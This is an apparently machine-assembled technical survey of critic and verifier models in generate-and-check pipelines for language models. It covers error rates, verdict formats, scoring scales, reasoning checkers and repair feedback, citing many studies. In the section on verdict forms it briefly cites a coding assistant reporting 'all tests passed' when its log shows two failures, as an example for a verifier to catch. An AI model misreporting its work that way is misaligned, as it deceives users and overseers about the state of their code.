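# Designing Critic and Verifier Models That Check Another Model's Answers: Verdicts, Feedback and Stopping Rules

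## What a generate-and-check pipeline is and how its errors are counted

In a generate-and-check pipeline, one language model (the generator) produces an answer and another (the checker) judges it before anyone relies on it. The generator and checker can also be the same model with different prompts. Depending on the judgement, the pipeline accepts the answer, sends it back for repair, replaces it with another or returns nothing. Developers build such pipelines for mathematics, programming, planning and factual questions, hoping that a wrong answer is easier to spot than to avoid.

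In the puzzle Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, a generator might propose 1 + 1 + 4 + 6, which a checker works out to be 12. The checker acts as a verifier if it returns a verdict, in this case a machine-readable "reject" that the pipeline acts on. It acts as a critic if it writes a critique, such as one pointing out that 12 is half the target and suggesting multiplying 4 by 6.

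One model often does both jobs in a single reply, which hides that each can fail separately. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) gave GPT-4 a set of Game of 24 expressions that all equalled 24. The model calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer.

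*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives three reasons why checking an answer should be easier than generating one. First, some problems take far more work to solve than to check. Second, facts are easier to recognise than to recall. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments with invented facts, models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. Third, a model can prefer prose that it could not have written. Stechly and colleagues doubt that the first reason applies to language models. It concerns how much computation an algorithm needs, and solving and checking may be equally hard for a model that answers from something closer to memory.

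### Three arrangements

The simplest pipeline filters independent answers and needs no critic. The generator answers, and the verifier accepts or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the generator starts again from the same prompt, without the failed attempt, until the verifier accepts an answer or the budget runs out. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, allowed ten attempts and kept the last answer if the verifier rejected them all. A more cautious design would return no answer. In a variant called best-of-N, which also needs no critic, the generator produces N answers up front, the checker scores each, and the pipeline returns the one with the highest score.

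A repair loop works on one answer instead. In the version that *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made popular, a model writes a draft and then, under a second prompt, writes feedback on it. The program then checks a stop condition, either a fixed number of rounds or a stop signal in the feedback. If the loop continues, the model rewrites the answer using the question and every earlier draft and critique. A filter that rejects a correct answer wastes a sample, but a repair loop sends the answer back to be rewritten, which may make it wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on the chance of that happening.

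The search loop adds outside evidence, and *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example. For a factual question, the model drafts an answer and writes a web query to test it, and a search tool returns up to 400 characters from the top page. The model can query again, up to a total of seven interactions, before it writes a critique and a corrected answer. The pipeline allows three corrections and stops early if the answer stays the same for two in a row. This stopping rule is convenient but a bit odd, since an answer can stay the same either because the evidence settled the question or because the searches found nothing useful.

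### What stands behind a verdict

Verifiers vary widely in how far their acceptance can be trusted. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. In Game of 24, a short program is sound if it checks that the expression equals 24 and uses each number once. A proof checker is also sound, provided the formal statement matches the theorem its author intended.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They are partial verifiers, because passing them shows only that the program works on those inputs. If a model also writes the tests, a bad test can fail a correct program. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each of its own Python programs. On the HumanEval benchmark, 1.4% of the programs that passed all their tests were wrong, and the loop raised the success rate from 80% to 91%. On the MBPP benchmark,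 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and the success rate fell from 80% to 77%. GPT-4 started at about 80% on both benchmarks, so the quality of the tests seems to be the main difference.

A language-model judge is not guaranteed to accept every correct answer or reject every wrong one. It is usually reference-free, meaning it is given the question and the answer to check but no known correct answer. Most problems with checkers come from judges of this kind, and the only way to find out how good one is is by counting its mistakes.

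### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Many papers call these the false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting both from one gives the verifier's discrimination, J, a statistic that medical testing has used since the 1950s. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict carries no information. The person who receives the answers cares most about precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

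Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers and 30% of them are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| All answers | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, yet only 56% of the answers that pass are correct, and 48% of all answers pass. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones by more than two to one here, so accepting 30% of the wrong answers lets through nearly as many as accepting 90% of the correct ones. These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.5.

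With the same verifier and a different generator, precision rises to 92% if 80% of the answers are correct and drops to 25% if only 10% are. J is 0.6 in both cases. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by J, or by a simple rescaling of it, because J does not change with the base rate. But verifiers with the same J can make different errors. One that rejects 40% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one also has a J of 0.6, yet its precision is 100%. A designer therefore needs both error rates and an estimate of how often the generator is right.

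Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead. Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting everything would have scored 76.4%. It rejected 95.8% of the correct colourings and accepted 6.5% of the wrong ones, which puts J just below zero. Checking a colouring takes one pass over the links, so GPT-4's poor result is also fairly strong evidence for their doubt about the "checking is easier" argument, at least for that model.

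The names of error rates can also cause confusion. Shinn and colleagues report 1.4% and 16.3% as false-positive rates, but these are the shares of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus precision. In the worked example, the false acceptance rate is 30% and one minus precision is 44%, so anyone comparing papers has to check which denominator each one uses.

### Why a rising pass rate proves little

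Wu and colleagues write the pass rate as a formula:

pass rate = false acceptance rate + J × share of answers that are correct

With the numbers above, the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. If the verifier's error rates stay fixed, a ten-point rise in the share of correct answers raises the pass rate by six points. But the error rates depend on the answers being checked, and a repair loop changes those answers. Suppose several rounds of critique make the answers tidier and more confident, so that the verifier now accepts 50% of the wrong ones, while careless rewrites cut the share of correct answers from 30% to 25%. The pass rate rises from 48% to 60%, which would look like a clear improvement to anyone tracking only passes, even though precision falls from 56% to 37.5%.

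Retrying inflates the pass rate even when the verifier does not change. If the generator has a 30% chance of being correct on every question and the pipeline resamples until the verifier accepts, then after ten attempts 99.9% of questions have an accepted answer, and 56% of those answers are correct, the same share as after one attempt. Lu and colleagues note that, in general, resampling moves accuracy towards the verifier's precision but not past it. They call the difference between that precision and the generator's own accuracy the verifier gain, which is 26 points here. In tests on 144 pairs of generator and verifier, the verifier gain predicted the measured improvement better at ten attempts than at three.

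Even the 26-point figure depends on every question being equally hard. Suppose the generator always gets three questions in ten right and always gets the other seven wrong. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer will eventually let a wrong answer through on each of those seven, so final accuracy is 30%, the same as without a verifier. Real generators fall between these two cases.

### What the early self-correction work found

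Current designs go back to three papers from the spring of 2023. Self-Refine used one model as both generator and critic on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 points. The large gains came on tasks such as dialogue and sentiment rewriting. On grade-school maths the gain was at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. About a quarter of its maths answers were wrong, so on those figures the critic missed at least three-quarters of the wrong answers.

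Reflexion split the checker into an evaluator, which judges the answer, and a self-reflection model, which gives feedback on it. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the full system solved 68%, compared with 60% for GPT-4 alone. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because the model had no reliable way to determine that a program already worked and kept editing. Similarly, in CRITIC, ChatGPT's score on three question-answering sets rose by 7.7 points with web search but only 2.3 without it.

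Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains from self-correction depended on using the known correct answer to decide when to stop. They tested the loop with and without this answer key. On GSM8K, the standard set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% after one round without it. With the key, the loop never rewrites a correct answer, and on a multiple-choice question each "wrong" verdict also rules out an option, so the gains with the key are very weak evidence of how a deployed system would perform.

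Huang and colleagues also found a problem in the prompts. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write a sentence that contains a long list of given concepts, and self-correction had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any self-correction, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the wider literature and similarly found that models could repair answers when they had reliable feedback, such as from a code interpreter. They found no major study that fairly showed that prompting a model to criticise itself works on general tasks, and they identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck. Stechly and colleagues give the cleanest demonstration, because they changed only the checker. GPT-4 solved 16% of their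 colouring problems in one attempt, 2% when it checked its own work, and 38% when a sound verifier told it only whether its answer was right or wrong.

Newer models can correct their own errors on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors and made very few correct answers wrong. On harder reasoning sets, the same models gained less, and revision turned up to 13% of all answers from correct to wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covered 29 open models on three benchmarks and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. A developer therefore cannot tell whether revision will help a given system without measuring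 it.

So adding a second model as a verifier does not guarantee better answers. The designer has to decide what the verifier should return (a bare verdict, a score, a list of errors, or advice), find out how reliable it is on answers from this particular generator, and decide when the loop should stop.

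## What form the verdict should take

*Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that reports "all tests passed" when its log records two failures. A verifier that compares the report with the log could return "reject" or a score of 3 out of 10. With a rubric (a list of criteria), it could mark "describes the change" as met and "gives the test results correctly" as not met. It could also quote "all tests passed" as the faulty passage. Any of these verdicts would stop the report from going straight to the user, but they differ in what they let the pipeline do next.

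| Verdict | What the pipeline can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Accept, reject or resample | How bad the answer is, and where it fails |
| Score | Rank answers, or move the threshold for acceptance | Which fault lowered the score |
| Verdict on each criterion | See which requirements failed, and weight them | Faults that no criterion covers |
| List of faulty passages | Highlight those passages or send them for repair | Things missing from the answer, which it cannot quote |

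A pipeline can always simplify a detailed verdict. A threshold turns a score into accept or reject, and any entry on an error list can count as a rejection. (Some designs add a third option, to challenge the answer.) But detailed verdicts take longer to generate, and changing what the checker has to return also changes its decisions. Asking for as much detail as possible and simplifying later therefore has drawbacks, whether or not the detail helps the generator with repairs.

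### True or false against a rating

The fullest comparison comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The checker judges every criterion, and a formula combines the results:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and deducts 2 points for a dangerous recommendation. An answer that meets the first two criteria but makes a dangerous recommendation scores (5 + 3 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

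The checker either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues used the scores to train small generators. The generator writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight get the same score, the generator learns nothing from that question. Ratings break many of these ties, since two answers that would both be marked "true" on a criterion can still get a 7 and a 9.

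The 16 comparisons covered two generators, each trained with two checkers, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and evaluated on four test sets. Ratings did better in 10 of the 16, which could easily be chance. With GPT-OSS-20B, however, they did better in seven of eight, by about one point out of 100 on average. With Qwen2.5-3B, they did better in only three of eight.

The better training results with ratings did not come from better judging. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true/false verdicts in all four of its settings (two generators, two subjects). Across both checkers, the critique supported the verdict less often with ratings in seven of eight settings. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but partly because the measure counts a 7 and an 8 as 90% agreement and a true and a false as none.

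The accuracy figures also need care because three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the reference labels. They voted on each true-or-false label, and their scores were averaged for ratings. Accuracy therefore means agreement with these models, and a verdict that repeats a mistake they share counts as correct. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained generators and audited the critiques, so any bias it has could affect most of the results.

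A pipeline that only accepts or rejects answers gains little from a score, since it has to apply a threshold anyway. Scores matter more when the pipeline compares answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, using GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B to give each answer a single score from 0 to 100. The selected answer beat a single direct answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with forty.

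In another test, the checker picked one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote feedback on them, and the generator revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Scoring unfinished answers was less reliable. When the generator continued only the partial answers that the checker scored highest, Llama-3.1-8B did worse on science questions at every budget than without a checker.

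The gains from best-of-N and revision would probably be smaller in a deployed pipeline. The checker used the grader's rubric both to score answers and to choose what to improve. Seeing that rubric is worryingly similar to seeing the answer key that inflated the early self-correction results, and most users' questions don't come with a rubric.

### Score ranges and averages

A designer who wants a score also has to choose its range. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, criteria and checker (GPT-5-mini) fixed, changed only the range, and converted every score to a scale of 0 to 100. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 20% of the scores moved by more than ten points when the range changed from 0–5 to 0–10. Rounding can't explain these changes, because the steps on a 0–5 range are 20 points apart and rounding to the nearest one moves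 a score by ten points at most.

Unusual ranges distorted scores far more. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the checker gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It was probably using 7 as a convenient top mark, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On MATH-500, 64.8% of the converted scores differed by more than ten points from those on the 0–5 range. Telling the checker to give a fully correct answer the maximum score cut that share to 3.2%. Nobody would choose this range in practice, but the instruction is only one sentence long and is worth adding to any scoring prompt. A threshold tuned on one range also needs retuning for another.

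There doesn't seem to be a single best score range. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range performed best on at least one.

The printed score also doesn't show how sure the checker was. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score and usually prints the most likely one. If it puts 60% on 4, it prints 4 whether the other 40% is on 5 or on 3. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.4 in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

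*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared taking a judge's most likely score with averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probability. On pairs of answers with a known preference, averaging did better in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time without reasoning beforehand, averaging raised its accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the improvement came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those. Increasing the scale from nine points to 99 did not help the most likely score, which still tied in 20% of pairs.

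*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a checker's separate scores for two answers disagree with its choice when it sees them side by side. With Llama-3.1-70B, this happened in 23.3% of pairs with printed scores on a five-point scale and in 14.9% with averaged scores on a 100-point scale. A pipeline that ranks answers should therefore use averaged scores where it can, but these require the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

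### One criterion at a time or all at once

With a rubric, the designer has to decide whether to check each criterion in a separate call or all of them together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default to avoid the halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. Separate calls take more compute, however, because the checker has to reread the question and answer for every criterion.

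Zhang and colleagues found that putting the whole rubric in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small checker marked more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. In one setting, the share of questions on which all eight answers tied rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, but only from 4.3% to 7.6% with GPT-OSS-20B.

The effect on the trained generators was smaller. Separate calls did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, again not far from chance. A designer with a strong checker and a long rubric can therefore reasonably combine the criteria in one call, but with a small checker, separate calls are probably worth the money.

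### Verdict first or critique first

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) makes the older case for reasoning before the verdict. Most trained verifiers at the time produced a score directly. The paper's verifiers generated text, so they could work through a solution step by step, and could do so several times and take a majority vote. Using them to choose among sampled answers raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3% on algorithmic tasks and from 73% to 93.4% on grade-school maths. Reasoning first helps because a language model writes one token at a time, so its verdict can draw on anything it has already written but not on anything it writes afterwards.

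Two years later, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared three formats on their rubrics: critique then verdict, verdict then critique, and verdict alone. Verdict then critique produced the best generator, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings. Its average advantage over critique then verdict was about 1.8 points out of 100 with the weaker checker, Qwen2.5-3B, and almost nothing with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak checker may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

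This effect may be smaller than it appears. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so verdict-first and verdict-alone should give similar results. Yet with the small checker, verdict-first gained 1.8 points over critique-first, while verdict-alone gained only 0.8. The other point, more than half of the total, presumably comes from the wording of the prompt or from chance. In a further test with a larger generator and checker, verdict-first won by less than a point on each of three test sets and lost by 3.5 points on the fourth.

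Giving the verdict first was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. Compared with critique-first, it made the checker more likely to accept answers, so false rejections fell and false acceptances rose, which is a bad tradeoff for a verifier whose main job is to keep wrong answers out. The critique also supported the verdict more often in seven of eight settings, but this is weak evidence of good judgement, since a checker that has already given its verdict can write a critique to justify it.

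The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible because they cover different tasks. To check a maths solution, a verifier has to redo some of the calculation, which it can't do in one token, while checking whether a medical answer mentions a side effect mostly takes reading. The critique-first prompt in the later study also asked the verifier to explain why the answer met or failed the criterion, which encourages it to justify a verdict more than to check carefully. For maths, code and other tasks that take several steps, the verifier should reason before giving its verdict. For simple criteria and a small verifier, it is worth testing a prompt that asks for the verdict first.

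### Checkers that reason in private

The order of the verdict and the explanation in the output matters less with reasoning models. These models work through the problem in a separate passage before they write the output, so the verdict can come first in the output and still follow the reasoning.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared checkers with and without reasoning on two tasks: detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that their sources do not support. Some of the models, such as QwQ-32B, had built-in reasoning that they could switch off. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but checkers did worse with it when false alarms had to be very rare. When its threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, a fine-tuned safety checker caught 40.0% of the unsafe ones without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

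Reasoning makes a checker overconfident, moving its probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when it is wrong. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. Once wrong verdicts are as confident as right ones, no threshold can separate them. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar effect with scores. Asking GPT-4o to explain before scoring an answer cut the spread of its score probabilities by more than half. Across the models they tested, averaged scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

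A pipeline that acts on a plain accept or reject should therefore usually let the checker reason. One that applies a strict threshold should also try the checker without reasoning, or combine the scores from the two modes. Chegini and colleagues found that combining them kept the strengths of both. The score should come from the token probabilities rather than the checker's stated confidence, which caught nothing at the 1% limit on several datasets.

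Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it a better checker. In *TrustJudge*, the separate scores from an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with its side-by-side choices in 29.7% of pairs, compared with 58.8% for a version trained for reasoning. The paper suggests that training on maths had damaged the model's ability to judge, but this result comes from only one model.

### Strict output formats

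The verdict should be in a format that software can parse, usually JSON, a text format with named fields. Developers can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it by blocking any token that would break the format. Both methods can make a model less accurate, though studies disagree about which lowers accuracy more.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on maths, science and logic. Asking for a structured format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement did most of the harm. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effects vary so much between models, a developer has to measure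 both on the checker they intend to use.

The largest drops in accuracy seem to come from formats that leave no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o solved 56% of a set of hard maths problems with free reasoning, 51% in plain JSON and 40% when the prompt contained a long description of the required fields. The smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote no reasoning beforehand and solved only 10% when the interface forced it to reply with a function call. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can return a wrong answer in a valid format, which is worse than broken JSON because the software has no error to catch.

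Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and convert its answer to the format in a second call, or by letting it think before writing the output. The newer commercial models in their study, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for JSON. These results come mainly from models solving problems rather than checking answers, but a strict format probably also reduces the accuracy of a verifier that has to redo a calculation. The safest design for such a verifier is to let it reason freely and put only the final verdict in the strict format.

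### Reading the alarm from an error list

An error list shows the pipeline where the problems are, but the checker has to write out every faulty passage. Gong and Chen found a way to get a fast accept or reject from such a checker, an open model with two billion parameters. It compares an answer with the evidence and returns a JSON list of the unsupported passages, each with a category. On their development data, the output always began with the same seven tokens, which open the JSON and name the list. The eighth token gives the verdict because it either leaves the list empty, meaning no errors, or opens the first entry.

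The simplest way to use this is to stop generating after the eighth token. Gong and Chen also tried adding the seven fixed tokens to the prompt, so the checker generates only one token. This is faster because a model can process prompt tokens together but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

On 2,015 answers from coding assistants, the one-token method took 68 seconds, 84.84% less than the 446 seconds the full lists took. F1, which combines the precision and recall of the alarms, was nearly the same, at 83.43 for the one-token method and 83.41 for the full lists. The one-token method missed 226 of 1,014 faulty answers (a false acceptance rate of about 22%) and flagged 87 of 1,001 sound ones (a false rejection rate of about 9%), which gives a J of about 0.69.

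Most of the time saved comes from stopping early, since the eight-token version took only 99 seconds. With software optimised for fast generation, moving the seven tokens into the prompt cut the time by a further 7% to 27%. The total number of input and output tokens fell by less than 1%, because the checker still has to read all the evidence, so developers who pay by the token shouldn't expect their bill to fall by 85%.

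Asking the same checker for a true-or-false field instead of a list changes the checker's instruction. On 1,026 development examples, F1 was 92.04 with the true-or-false field and 94.36 with the first token of the list. The true-or-false version raised fewer false alarms but caught 88.1% of the faulty answers, compared with 94.7% for the list version. It also needed an enforced format, because without one 659 of the 1,026 replies were unusable. A tuned threshold might narrow the gap, so these results do not prove that lists are better in general.

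Gong and Chen also tested whether the alarm depends on the evidence. They built pairs of examples with the same answer but opposite facts in the record, and the checker judged both examples correctly in all 48 pairs. The records were simple and literal, so the test shows that the checker reads the evidence but not that it can handle subtle conflicts.

The pipeline can still detect that something in the answer is unsupported, but it no longer locates the passage, so it can hold the answer back or send it to a person but cannot highlight the error. Letting the checker finish its first quotation recovers most of the locations but reduces the time saving to 52%. With only the first quotation, 14 of the 875 alarms had no usable location, compared with one for the full lists, where a later quotation can make up for a first one that doesn't match the text.

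The method works only if the checker gives its verdict before its explanation. If it writes a critique first, the text before the verdict varies each time, so the developer cannot supply it in advance. The method therefore suits screening claims against a log or document better than checking a long calculation. A pipeline that needs the locations of errors could run the one-token check on every answer and request the full list only for those it flags, which would have been 875 of the 2,015 answers in this test.

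## What feedback helps the generator repair its answer

In a repair loop, the checker's feedback to the generator can be a simple rejection, or it can also include where the answer failed, what was wrong, or what would have been acceptable. More detail gives the checker more chances to be wrong, so a designer needs to know which details lead to better repairs.

### One rejection written three ways

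*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tests most directly which feedback helps a generator repair its answer. It uses 50 small text-adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that takes two steps to reach. The generator writes a plan of up to four commands, and the game verifies the plan by running the commands. If a command is impossible at that point, the plan fails and the generator tries again, up to four calls in total.

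In one game, the generator planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. (The software counts from zero and calls it command 1.) The pipeline could report this failure in three ways:

| Form | Message to the generator |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The plan failed. |
| Diagnostic | Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state. |
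| Full repair information | Command 1 failed. The plan had "open chest". The game would have accepted any of these 12 commands: "close type 4 chest", …, "take spork from type 4 chest". |

After receiving the full information, the generator replaced its last two commands with "examine type 4 chest" and "take spork from type 4 chest", and won.

Ray and Goyal compared the diagnostic with the full information, written as prose or JSON, and with a JSON version that left out the alternatives. They did not test the bare verdict. Every retry also included the rejected plan.

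| Feedback after a rejection | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (of 50) | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command, in JSON | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from the alternatives, which added 18 wins for Qwen and 20 for Llama. The syntax made little difference to wins, with prose coming within one game of JSON for both models. The JSON version needed fewer calls (130 against 147 for Qwen), but it also included a fixed label for the type of failure, so the format may not explain the difference. With the diagnostic alone, raising the limit from four calls to eight won no further games for either model on a subset of 15 games.

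With the diagnostic, 35 of Qwen's 36 losses ended on an impossible command, which helps explain this. In the example, the original plan had "take spork", while the game's own list has "take spork from type 4 chest", so the list probably helps partly by supplying the game's vocabulary. Qwen could not have worked out that wording from the error message. The list can also contain the winning move, which is a big hint in a two-step game.

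A verifier that checks a form field or an agent's choice of tool can often list every acceptable replacement, but few others can. A compiler, for example, can't list every correct program. Feedback also can't help with a fault that the verifier misses. Ray and Goyal ran Qwen on 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. Every first answer passed its visible test, so the loop stopped without repairing the one answer that failed the hidden tests.

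### When more detail makes no difference

Stechly and colleagues also varied the feedback while keeping the verifier fixed, and found that the level of detail mostly did not matter. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each problem. When an answer was wrong, a sound verifier reported either just that fact, the first error, or every error. They also tested fresh attempts from the original prompt, with no feedback. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

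| | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Outside Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, more detailed feedback changed the result by at most four points, which could easily be due to chance with only 100 problems. Fresh attempts kept most or all of the gain. They also use less compute than repair because the prompt does not grow with each failure, so 25 fresh attempts can fit within a compute budget that 25 rounds of repair would exceed.

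Blocksworld is a clear exception. Pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, which is higher than the score from 25 fresh attempts. In the 2024 draft of their paper, Stechly and colleagues did not include this puzzle and concluded that the content of a critique doesn't matter. They added it to the published version, where they say only that the level of feedback "often" doesn't seem to matter.

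A rough calculation by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, shows why one puzzle might differ from the others. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each. The number of attempts needed to search all the possibilities depends on the feedback:

- right or wrong only: about S^L attempts
- location of the first error: about S × L attempts
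- the correct step at the first error: about L attempts

With five steps and ten options, these come to 100,000, 50 and 5. A language model doesn't choose its steps at random, so the actual numbers are far smaller, but the calculation shows how much it can help to know where an error is.

Detailed feedback relies on the generator being able to fix one step and keep the rest. This suits Blocksworld, because the actions before the first impossible one are still legal and the prompt contains the rules for choosing another. In graph colouring, recolouring one of two clashing points can cause a new clash elsewhere. In Game of 24, learning that 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 makes 12 rules out only one of many expressions. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld but gives the actions meaningless names such as "feast" and "succumb". Detailed feedback did not help there, presumably because GPT-4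 could not use messages written in those terms.

The text games fit the same explanation. With the location alone, the generator still had to guess which commands the game would accept, while the list cut the options to twelve. Detailed feedback should therefore help when it removes most of the options, the generator can act on it, and a local fix leaves the rest of the answer intact. Fresh attempts are a better default when errors depend on one another, the generator succeeds fairly often, and running a sound verifier takes little compute.

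Zhang and colleagues also tested three kinds of critique on maths questions. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that reinforcement learning had stopped improving and that failed all four of its attempts on 29% of the training questions. They then asked it to revise its failed solutions:

| Critique | Failed questions repaired |
|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| The same, with the correct final answer | 6.9% |
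| A step-by-step evaluation written by a model | 55.4% |

Surprisingly, giving the model the final answer did not help, even though it could have copied it. Step-by-step critiques did far better, although only 60% of them were valid. However, a critique that works through the whole solution can contain much of the correct one, so part of this gain may come from the critic solving the problem for the generator.

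The three kinds of feedback differed much less in effect when Zhang and colleagues used the revisions to train the generator, in a method they call Critique-GRPO. Average accuracy on eight test sets was 44.6% with the bare verdict, 45.3% with the final answer added and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. The best method that trained on right-or-wrong rewards alone reached 42.7%.

### The pull of the failed answer

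A repair prompt usually contains the failed answer as well as the feedback, and the failed answer can do harm. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated their effects using small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 Python tasks. After a failure, the model had up to eight more tries with either the original prompt alone, the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, or the failed program and real test output.

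With the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), fresh attempts solved 74.9% of the tasks. Showing the model its failed program cut this to 68.8%, and adding the test output did not change that figure. Across the three model sizes, 33–68% of the programs written after seeing the failed one were near-copies of it, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. The penalty was smaller for stronger models, and at seven billion parameters all the methods were roughly tied. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) similarly found that small code models did no better with their own near-miss program or a record of its execution than with a placebo that contained no information.

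How good these results look depends on the baseline. On the smallest model, Verma's test feedback gained 12.2 points over a single attempt but lost 6.1 points against the same number of fresh attempts. A developer who compares the loop only with a single attempt will credit the feedback with gains that come from trying again.

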